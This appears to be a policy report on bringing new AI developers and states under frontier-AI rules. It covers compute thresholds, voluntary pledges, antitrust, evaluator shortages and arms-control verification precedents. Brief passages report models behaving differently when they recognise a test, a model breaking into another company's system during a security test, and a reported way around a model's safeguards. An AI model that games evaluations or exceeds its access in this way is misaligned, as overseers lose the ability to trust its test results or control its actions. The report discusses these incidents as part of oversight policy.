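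Entrants that build on someone else's open weights can be even harder to cover. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for a model of this size would be almost 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York count the original training run toward the compute threshold for a frontier model, but both define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. A company that adds a small amount of training to a downloaded model therefore appears to be exempt.

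Legislators went easy on small companies to avoid, in the words of SB 53, "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and complaints that safety rules keep out new competitors are common. But revenue reflects how many customers a company has, which is a poor guide to how far behind the frontier it is. New York's original bill used a better test, training costs of $100 million. The start-up's training run would have cost about four times that amount, but the final version uses a revenue test like California's instead.

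SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may later pose significant catastrophic risk and that another law may then be needed. It directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

### Finding the companies the tests miss

The least burdensome remedy would be to require a short notice from every developer that plans to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of revenue. A start-up that can pay $400 million for a training run could easily file one. Regulators would then know that the company existed and could decide whether it needed closer attention, though the notice itself would not make the company safer. This remedy still relies on the company to report itself and on compute as a measure of danger, and each of the other remedies addresses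 at least one of these weaknesses.

A capability trigger would apply to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, however little compute it took to train. Anthropic suggests that governments may need one as the compute required for dangerous models falls. The developer has to notice the capability first, because nobody else can test the model before release. Testing also requires a model that is at least partly trained, and by then someone could already steal it. A developer can evade the trigger fairly easily by running weak tests or avoiding the ones it expects to fail, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Capability tests meet both criteria poorly, so they work better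 as a second stage, with compute determining who must test and the results determining what happens next.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead of the model. They argue that much of the risk depends on how a developer behaves across all its work, including its security and its internal use of unfinished systems, and that the compute behind a single model is an unreliable sign of who needs supervision. The trigger could instead be a company's total spending on AI research and development. The company would know from its own budget that it was covered, possibly before it started training, and its investors would know too. It could try to stay below the limit by moving work to contractors or sister companies, or by accepting chips from an investor in place of cash. The state laws already address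 the use of sister companies by adding affiliates' revenue to the company's own.

Where a spending threshold is set matters as much as having one. Anthropic's $1 billion threshold leaves out the start-up, while a $500 million threshold would include it. No plausible threshold would cover a small team that fine-tunes or steals a model. The law should therefore apply to any company that meets either the spending test or the compute test. Anthropic's proposal covers fewer companies because it requires them to meet both the compute test and a size test.

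Cloud providers could report large training runs by their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The companies would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have revealed an American start-up. If a rule also covered American customers, a regulator could learn of a four-month training run more than three months before it ended, even if the developer said nothing.

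A provider knows who pays for the chips, how many they rent and for how long, but may find it harder to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. A developer could also split the work among providers. If four providers each supplied a quarter of the start-up's compute, each would see 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below a 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime in 1986 to break up transactions to avoid a report. An AI rule could copy that ban and have one agency add up the reports on each customer. Neither measure would help with a developer that owned its chips or rented them in a country that did not take part.

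The last remedy is a power to name a particular company or model. The regulator still has to learn that the new company exists, perhaps through an employee's warning or a customer's complaint, but it can then act without waiting for any threshold to be met. This can be fast. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and by the next day the company had disabled both for all customers, according to the Miami Herald. A named company has few ways to escape except to challenge the decision in court or move its work to another legal entity.

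The same episode is a good argument for limiting the power. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labelling it a national security threat. According to FGS Global, officials justified the order by pointing to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said the same standard would stop almost all new releases if applied to everyone. A start-up in the same position might not survive the loss of its customers long enough to win an appeal.

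Financial regulation has a slower process with more protections for companies. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators place individual non-bank companies under Federal Reserve supervision if their failure could threaten the financial system. A company could request a hearing and challenge its designation in court. The council made its first designations in 2013, three years after the law passed. It designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, and a judge overturned the designation in 2016. AI regulators could not wait three years, but they could impose temporary duties at once and hold a hearing within a few weeks. This would keep most of the speed of automatic coverage and let a wrongly designated company have the duties lifted.

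### Enforcement so far

There is little enforcement to learn from yet. The EU's powers over general-purpose models are four months old, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, prefers to start with technical discussions with the provider. It will use its formal powers when the discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This approach is reasonable with a newcomer that wants to comply, but it would waste time with one that does not.

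The closest case involving a fairly new foreign developer came under a different law. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. xAI was founded only in 2023, but its chatbot was built into a network already large enough to fall under that law's strictest rules. A start-up without such a platform would not have been exposed to those rules in the same way.

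The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets businesses that build products on someone else's model report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These reports could help the Commission find less visible companies, such as a foreign newcomer that sells to European companies without notifying anyone, though customers may be reluctant to report a supplier they depend on.

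California is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The summaries will be anonymous, so readers may not be able to tell whether any new company has reported an incident.

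## Voluntary commitments and newcomers

Unlike a law, a voluntary pledge covers only the companies that sign it. Pledges still matter to newcomers, partly because governments may later turn them into law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, leaves that possibility open. A start-up that ignores the Accord today could be legally bound in a few years by promises its rivals wrote for themselves.

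### How a company joins, and what refusal costs

The British and South Korean governments themselves recruited the signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The first 16 included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government, the signatories promised in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official list of signatories and was last updated on 7 February 2025. Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20 organisations.

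Each signatory was supposed to publish a safety framework by a summit in France. METR counted 12 companies with such a framework in March 2025, and the remaining signatories faced no penalty. Companies had also been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

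The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit for joint work on safety. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 after making safety promises to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. An applicant must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's projects. The Forum decides who qualifies. It cannot fine anyone, but a company outside it misses the members' private exchanges about threats and vulnerabilities, which could make that company's models less safe.

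Joining the EU's Code of Practice is much simpler, because a provider only has to fill in a form and email it to the AI Office. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), since following the Code is an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act. Bertuzzi adds in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must prove by other means that it meets them.

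Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Partial signing could help newcomers. For instance, a start-up with an unresolved copyright dispute could sign the safety chapter now instead of staying out altogether.

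The Code began with 26 signatories in August 2025. The Commission listed 28 in April 2026 but 21 in September, not counting xAI. Eight small organisations had left the list and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on its page. None of the 21 is a Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

### The White House Accord

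The Accord is a one-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
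- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports of both.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the American Accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed the text, but neither signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The heads of AMD and Palantir also attended without signing (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Large companies evidently choose the pledges that suit them. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, and in November Microsoft (2026) announced its own initiative with more than 40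 organisations to develop open standards for AI transparency and security. Meta refused the EU Code and then drafted the American Accord.

Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord something "the whole industry could come to", but no other company appears to have joined since. On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set dates for implementing the Accord, and the White House named the same six companies, with SpaceX in place of its subsidiary xAI. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim for a first review by its board committee by 31 January 2027.

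| Pledge | Founding members | Later joiners | How to join | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies | 4 by February 2025 | Agree to the text | Bad publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Meta | Apply and meet the Forum's criteria | No legal penalty |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | 26 companies | List now at 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Send a form to the AI Office | Loss of a simple way to prove compliance; fines if the company also breaches the AI Act |
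| White House Accord (2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | None named by 3 December 2026 | No announced procedure | No legal penalty |

Only the Code gives a reluctant company a strong reason to sign, because a law backs it. The other three depend on an invitation or on reputation, which a new company may not have yet. Governments can at least invite more companies. The Biden administration followed its first set of voluntary commitments in 2023 with a second round that brought in eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, as Saenz reported in *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. A yearly round would be too slow for AI, since a well-funded entrant can catch up with a published method in about a year.

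### The charge that incumbents write the rules

Smaller companies complain that the audits and paperwork these rules require cost about the same for every company, so only large ones can easily afford them. They also complain that an agreement to slow down would preserve the leaders' advantage even if compliance were free.

In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that whoever has the strongest model in an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, told NPR that a "privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission,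 warned that rivals who are locked out must sell to an incumbent or close.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further and argues that the leading AI companies would profit from slowing down because they could cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken. It compares Amodei's plan with a Depression-era proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. The spending argument fits OpenAI, whose losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, better than Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was winning the race it proposed to slow. That is a reason to doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down merely to save money, though a leader has an interest in keeping its lead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI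 safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points to another commercial interest, noting that the big American developers are warning of danger while cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their market lead.

Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on what kind of limit they accept. If Bellamy's institute is six months behind and everyone stops for a year, it will still be six months behind at the end. If the leaders instead agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they can show that doing so is safe, the institute can keep working and reach the same level after six months. A ceiling therefore helps followers catch up, which a freeze prevents. But a ceiling works only if each follower has joined by the time it reaches that level, because otherwise it could go past the companies that are waiting. In this example, the members would have six months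 to bring the institute in.

Secrecy makes the complaints of smaller companies much more convincing, because a start-up cannot prepare to meet conditions that it is not allowed to read. In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework with leading developers under which they can submit a model for government review for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, that only a handful of companies took part in the discussions, and that even they had no clear definition of a "state-of-the-art" model. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval.

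### Why antitrust law makes this harder

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", regardless of any good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an AI slowdown as a restriction of output, which is per se illegal if its only purpose is to restrict output. Companies therefore take a much greater legal risk by promising to slow down together than by promising to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

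Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that they agreed on safety tests, not on price or output. They may soon have to, because four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging an illegal deal to slow development.

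Newcomers make this legal problem worse. If the members leave them out, the agreement may fail, and it may look like a private arrangement among the strongest firms. To bind newcomers, the members need a way to pressure a company that refuses. The obvious method would be to deny it chips, cloud computing or a safety certificate, but an agreement among competitors to do that could be an illegal boycott.

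Two older cases show the risk. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against by-laws of the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, that let a member obstruct the admission of a competing paper. In 1961 the Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a trade association that had refused its product a seal of approval. The company alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas utilities in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. An AI safety certificate controlled by the leading developers could lead to a similar lawsuit. The Accord contains no such certificate, but its signatories include Nvidia, which sells most of the chips a newcomer would need, and Google, which rents them out. If those two agreed with the other signatories to refuse to supply non-signatories, a court would probably take the agreement more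 seriously than a boycott by firms with little market power.

### Answers to both objections

Size thresholds can reduce the cost of compliance for small companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, has several tiers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, large developers would need a yearly audit, but only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed assessor. No start-up is near that level. However, thresholds do not address the complaint that a freeze preserves the leaders' position, and a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt from the strictest checks.

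Government supervision is a better answer to the cartel charge. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby for one together. But informal approval is not enough. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the Accord would probably not protect a later agreement among its signatories to slow down. Karpf wants the state involved for a different reason. Amodei's model is the supervisors who work inside banks, but they are there because the government requires it, and Karpf doubts that monitoring works without the threat of fines.

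Congress could also create a legal safe harbour, a defined activity that antitrust law will not punish. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and, if the partners notify the authorities, limits the damages they may have to pay. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption would help with warnings about a hacked model but would not cover a joint slowdown. The Defense Production Act is broader and lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, with officials attending their meetings. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies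 during the pandemic.

Open admission criteria would help with both charges. Any company that met published conditions could join. An outside body would decide on each application within a fixed time and give reasons, and the applicant could appeal. The newspaper and gas-burner cases both depended on competitors' power to keep a rival out, so a regime that took this power away from its members would be much easier to defend in court. Under these rules, members could safely agree on tests, security and incident reports, but any limit on the speed of development should come from a government.

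### What compliance costs a small developer

Nobody seems to have measured what frontier safety rules cost a small developer. The objections from Cohere, Perplexity and Bellamy's institute are predictions, and the laws are too recent to have produced much data. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated for the Commission that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost a company without one €193,000 to €330,000. That estimate applies to a different part of the AI Act, which covers uses such as hiring software.

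Privacy law provides better evidence, though from another industry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the start of the EU's data protection regulation in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European users. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were most active. Customers who fear a fine may therefore move to a larger supplier even if a smaller one complies. An AI regime could reduce this effect by giving a compliant newcomer the same public status as a large member.

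The leading companies' spending on evaluation is a poor guide to the minimum a newcomer would need to spend. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, five times the annual revenue of the start-up in the earlier example, which had $40 million in sales and spent about $400 million on one training run. A basic arrangement could cost far less. Five evaluators at $400,000 each, the figure Karpf gives for advertised entry-level pay at Anthropic, would cost $2 million a year, or 0.5% of that training run. Even if computing and overheads made it ten times as expensive, the start-up could afford it. A regime should not require such an arrangement from a university group that fine-tunes open models, because the group could not afford it.

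### Bringing a company in within four months

The Accord's deadlines suggest a reasonable timetable for newcomers. Its signatories gave themselves about three months from signing to hire an auditor and four to hold a first board review. A new company could have the same 120 days as a provisional member, starting when it tells a regulator that it plans a large training run. It would get help immediately and take on duties in stages. At the end, it would either become a full member or publicly lose its provisional status. If the regime caused a delay, the company would keep that status until somebody could assess the company.

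Incident reporting should start on a newcomer's first day because it takes little effort and the newcomer benefits at once. In summer 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's system during a security test, after the contractor Irregular misconfigured the test environment. According to Nolan, Irregular said this was the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. A start-up about to run a similar test would want to hear about such a mistake within hours.

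Within 30 days, the company would adopt a safety policy for its model. The policy would name the capabilities the company considers dangerous, the test results that would make it stop or add protections, and the person with the authority to delay a release. The regime could supply a template, as the EU Code does for model documentation. A copied policy might help little in a crisis, so an assessor should ask the company to work through a realistic case, such as discovering the week before launch that its model gives useful help with a pathogen.

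Security help would come next, since a thief could steal the model before testing is finished. The newcomer could train on a cloud provider's protected cluster, and a specialist could check who has access to the weights. Competitors should not do this checking, because they would see the newcomer's methods, and exchanging sensitive business information could also create an antitrust problem.

Shared testing would start as soon as the company had a partly trained model. The company would run the same tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks as the other members, so it would not have to design its own and the results would be comparable. A government institute could keep the most dangerous questions, and some that no developer had seen, so that companies could not train their models to pass. Every member state should accept the results so that the start-up does not have to pay for the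 same test several times.

Finally, outside evaluators would check that the company does what its policy promises. This is the hardest part to provide quickly because few people can do it.

### Too few evaluators

An evaluator needs to understand frontier training well enough to notice what a company has left out, and the companies are competing to hire the same people. Karpf argues that evaluators on much lower pay will eventually apply for jobs at the company they assess, and quotes the writer SE Gyges's judgement that METR is neither independent enough nor well enough staffed to check Anthropic. The Accord adds to the demand for evaluators because all six signatories have to find an outside auditor by the end of December, and it sets no common auditor or testing method that would let them share the work, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Large companies that sign long contracts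 first could leave newcomers with nobody to hire, even without meaning to.

Suppose that 100 people are qualified and independent, and that each of the six signatories takes ten of them. The other 40 could form eight teams of five. If each team stays permanently inside one company, the regime can admit only eight newcomers. If each team instead moves on after an eight-week entry review, the eight teams can assess 16 companies within the 120 days. With 20 applicants at once, the last four would wait almost six months for their reviews to be completed. These figures are invented, but they support using short entry reviews for newcomers and permanent teams only for the companies with the most capable models. Results from the shared tests could determine the order of the reviews.

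A rule for newcomers should therefore account for how many evaluators exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license assessors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine every year whether there were enough assessors and whether new ones could enter the market. Regulators could also require licensed assessors to reserve some of their time for new companies, or they could lend out government staff while the market grows.

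Who pays the evaluators also matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan took a random half of the plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. An AI regime could easily copy the central pool, with members paying according to their size, so that a start-up would not have to outbid Anthropic for an evaluator. Random assignment would be harder with only eight teams, several of which might recently have worked for the newcomer's main rival.

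## Bringing in a state and checking its starting position

A state can join a treaty in a day by depositing a signed document with the government or organisation that keeps the text. The other members then want to know what the new member holds, which can take decades to establish. The state's initial declaration must be correct, meaning that everything in it is accurate, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing. Inspectors check correctness by visiting the declared sites and counting, weighing and taking samples. To check completeness, they have to look for undeclared sites, and they can never be certain that they have looked everywhere.

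Nuclear inspectors have to check that a state's declaration of its nuclear material is both correct and complete. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that a safeguards agreement obliges the IAEA to cover all of a state's nuclear material, including any the state has failed to report. Yet for years inspectors mostly visited declared sites. In 1995, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify completeness as well as correctness, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021).

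### From signature to routine monitoring

A state that accedes to the NPT becomes a member at once, but inspections cannot begin until it concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, for which the treaty allows 18 months. Within about two months of that agreement taking effect, the state submits its initial declaration, and inspectors begin to check it. The agency then updates the verified inventory from the state's later reports, and inspectors return at intervals to check it. This routine monitoring continues for as long as the state remains a member.

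The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is quicker because the treaty contains its own inspection rules. It takes effect for a new member 30 days after accession. The member then has another 30 days to submit its declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

Three states went through these steps at very different speeds:

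| Step | North Korea (NPT) | South Africa (NPT) | Syria (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accession | December 1985 | July 1991 | 14 September 2013 |
| Inspection rules take effect | April 1992 | September 1991 | 14 October 2013, though Syria applied them from September |
| Initial declaration | May 1992 | October 1991 | 23 October 2013 |
| First inspections | May 1992 | November 1991 | October 2013 |
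| Finding on completeness | Incomplete | No sign of gaps in 1993; stronger finding in 2010 | Incomplete; corrections continue |

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT because it wanted reactors. The Soviet Union would apparently supply two only if North Korea joined, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). Joining met that condition, so North Korea had little reason to hurry over the safeguards agreement, which took effect almost five years after the treaty's deadline. The IAEA was partly to blame for the delay, since it had first sent the wrong type of agreement.

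A United Nations document records that inspections began in May 1992, the month North Korea submitted its initial report. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in one experiment in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because one plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated from spent fuel. The samples indicated several rounds of separation. The declared plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly produced by separating it, which suggested to the IAEA that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

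The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which it can do when ordinary visits cannot settle a question. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty, and it did so in 2003. Inspectors had found within a few months that the declaration was wrong, but they never found out how much plutonium was missing.

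### South Africa

South Africa had already dismantled its six nuclear bombs when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but it did not tell the IAEA that they had existed. It did not have to, because a nuclear declaration lists material but not how the owner used it in the past. South Africa could therefore report its highly enriched uranium accurately without mentioning weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993.

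The inspectors' main task was to find out whether South Africa's enrichment plant had made more uranium than the government declared. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope in its product and leaves the remainder in its waste, so the quantities have to balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

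If a state hides some of the product, the right-hand side comes out too small. The first calculations for South Africa showed an apparent discrepancy. The government gave inspectors the plant's old operating and accounting records. After studying them for months, the agency judged that, allowing for measurement error, the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. In September 1993 it reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete. It did not reach its strongest finding, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until 2010.

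Conditions for this work were unusually good because the plant had closed, its records had survived, and the government wanted the world to believe it. However, the inspectors could not verify that no engineer had kept a copy of the technical documents about the bombs, most of which officials had shredded before de Klerk's announcement. Copies of a design are harder to account for than uranium, which can be weighed, because they can be kept in any number of places.

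### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of military action. On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The Syrian government denied responsibility but, under pressure from Russia and the United States, agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avert American air strikes, according to the Hindustan Times article *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan on 14 September. Syria acceded to the convention the same day and promised to apply it immediately, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, which oversaw the disarmament.

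Syria handed over a first list within five days and its formal declaration within six weeks. *Syria's CW declaration*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes the declaration as 714 pages long. It covered about 1,000 tonnes of chemicals in the most dangerous category, mostly ingredients for chemical weapons, and 290 tonnes of other chemicals. It also listed 1,230 unfilled munitions and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Ships began taking chemicals out of the country in January 2014, and by 20 August an American vessel, the Cape Ray, had finished destroying the most dangerous of them at sea. Syria's declared chemicals were almost all gone within a year, while the convention had given its original members ten years to destroy their stocks.

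Syria acted because of the threat of force, but much of its speed came from outside help. OPCW experts helped Syria write its declaration. Uzumcu (2024), who led the organisation at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the EU paid into a fund for the mission. Foreign ships and factories destroyed chemicals that Syria could not have destroyed safely during a civil war. The inspection rules already existed, so nobody had to negotiate them while the threat was fresh.

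This speed left only a weak check on whether Syria had declared everything. American intelligence had pointed to at least 45 sites, about twice as many as Syria declared. The Trench argued in 2013 that the figures might be compatible, because several facilities could share one site. That was reasonable at the time but proved too generous. The joint mission closed once the declared chemicals had left Syria, and an OPCW team spent the next decade asking about the gaps, with much less leverage than the negotiators had in 2013. According to OPCW investigators, the Syrian air force used sarin twice in Al-Lataminah in March 2017, after Syria had supposedly given up all its stocks. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which Newsday notes was the first time they had done this to any member.

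### What has come to light since 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look again. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report, counted 26 declared locations in May and said that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited just over 20 locations in 14 months. At that pace, the rest would take several more years.

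Samples from barrels buried in Syria contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June, the government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration it had inherited (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). It destroyed 42 of the bombs in August under OPCW supervision. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

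Russia, which sheltered Assad, rejects much of this. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes Russia's UN ambassador accusing the OPCW of dragging out the process in order to blame the former government. The physical finds make that accusation hard to accept, since the current government has declared weapons that Assad's government left out.

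Goodwill has not solved the problem either. In June 2026, 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after inspectors learned of them. Regional fighting forced the inspectors to leave the country in March. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

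The 2013 deal was right to let removal begin before the declaration was complete. If the negotiators had insisted on a complete declaration first, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals might have stayed in a war zone for years. The mistake was to let the pressure drop once the declared stocks had gone. A regime can act on a partial declaration immediately if it keeps asking what is missing and withholds some benefits until it has better answers.

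### An initial declaration for AI

An AI regime would need a similar list from each new member, covering its AI chips, the data centres that house them, its large training runs, the resulting models, and the people who did the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways to check such claims when a government with billions of dollars to spend might be cheating. They conclude that many kinds of agreement are probably verifiable, but that inspectors would need physical access to data centres because most of the technical alternatives are years from ready.

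Chips are the easiest item to count. Scher and Thiergart suggest a register of who owns each chip and where it is, which inspectors would check by looking for a random sample of the registered chips. The sample can be small. If a state declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1% of them, an inspector who looks for 300 serial numbers chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. Cameras and seals could then show whether chips leave the building between visits.

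Sampling tests only the correctness of what a state has registered, so inspectors would start from sales records to look for unregistered chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so manufacturers' shipments give a fairly good total for each country. But a sales record names only the first buyer, and chips are easy to resell or smuggle. Sales records would also be of little use for chips that a state makes itself, as China does, unless inspectors could enter the factory. Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of where these chips were.

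The missing 1% in the example, 1,000 chips, could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in under ten months at the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100. Chemical weapons corrode in storage, but hidden chips would become more useful for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, the same chips could train a much stronger model next year. An omission that inspectors reasonably tolerate at accession could therefore become dangerous before they find the chips.

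Large **data centres** are easy to check. A site with 50,000 H100s draws around 70 megawatts, so it needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellite images can show. Electricity companies' records can confirm how much power it uses. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find undeclared sites of about this size. They advise against relying on a search to find smaller ones, because a state could hide AI chips among ordinary computers or split a training run between several buildings. The 1,000 hidden chips would use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, and could fit in an ordinary office block.

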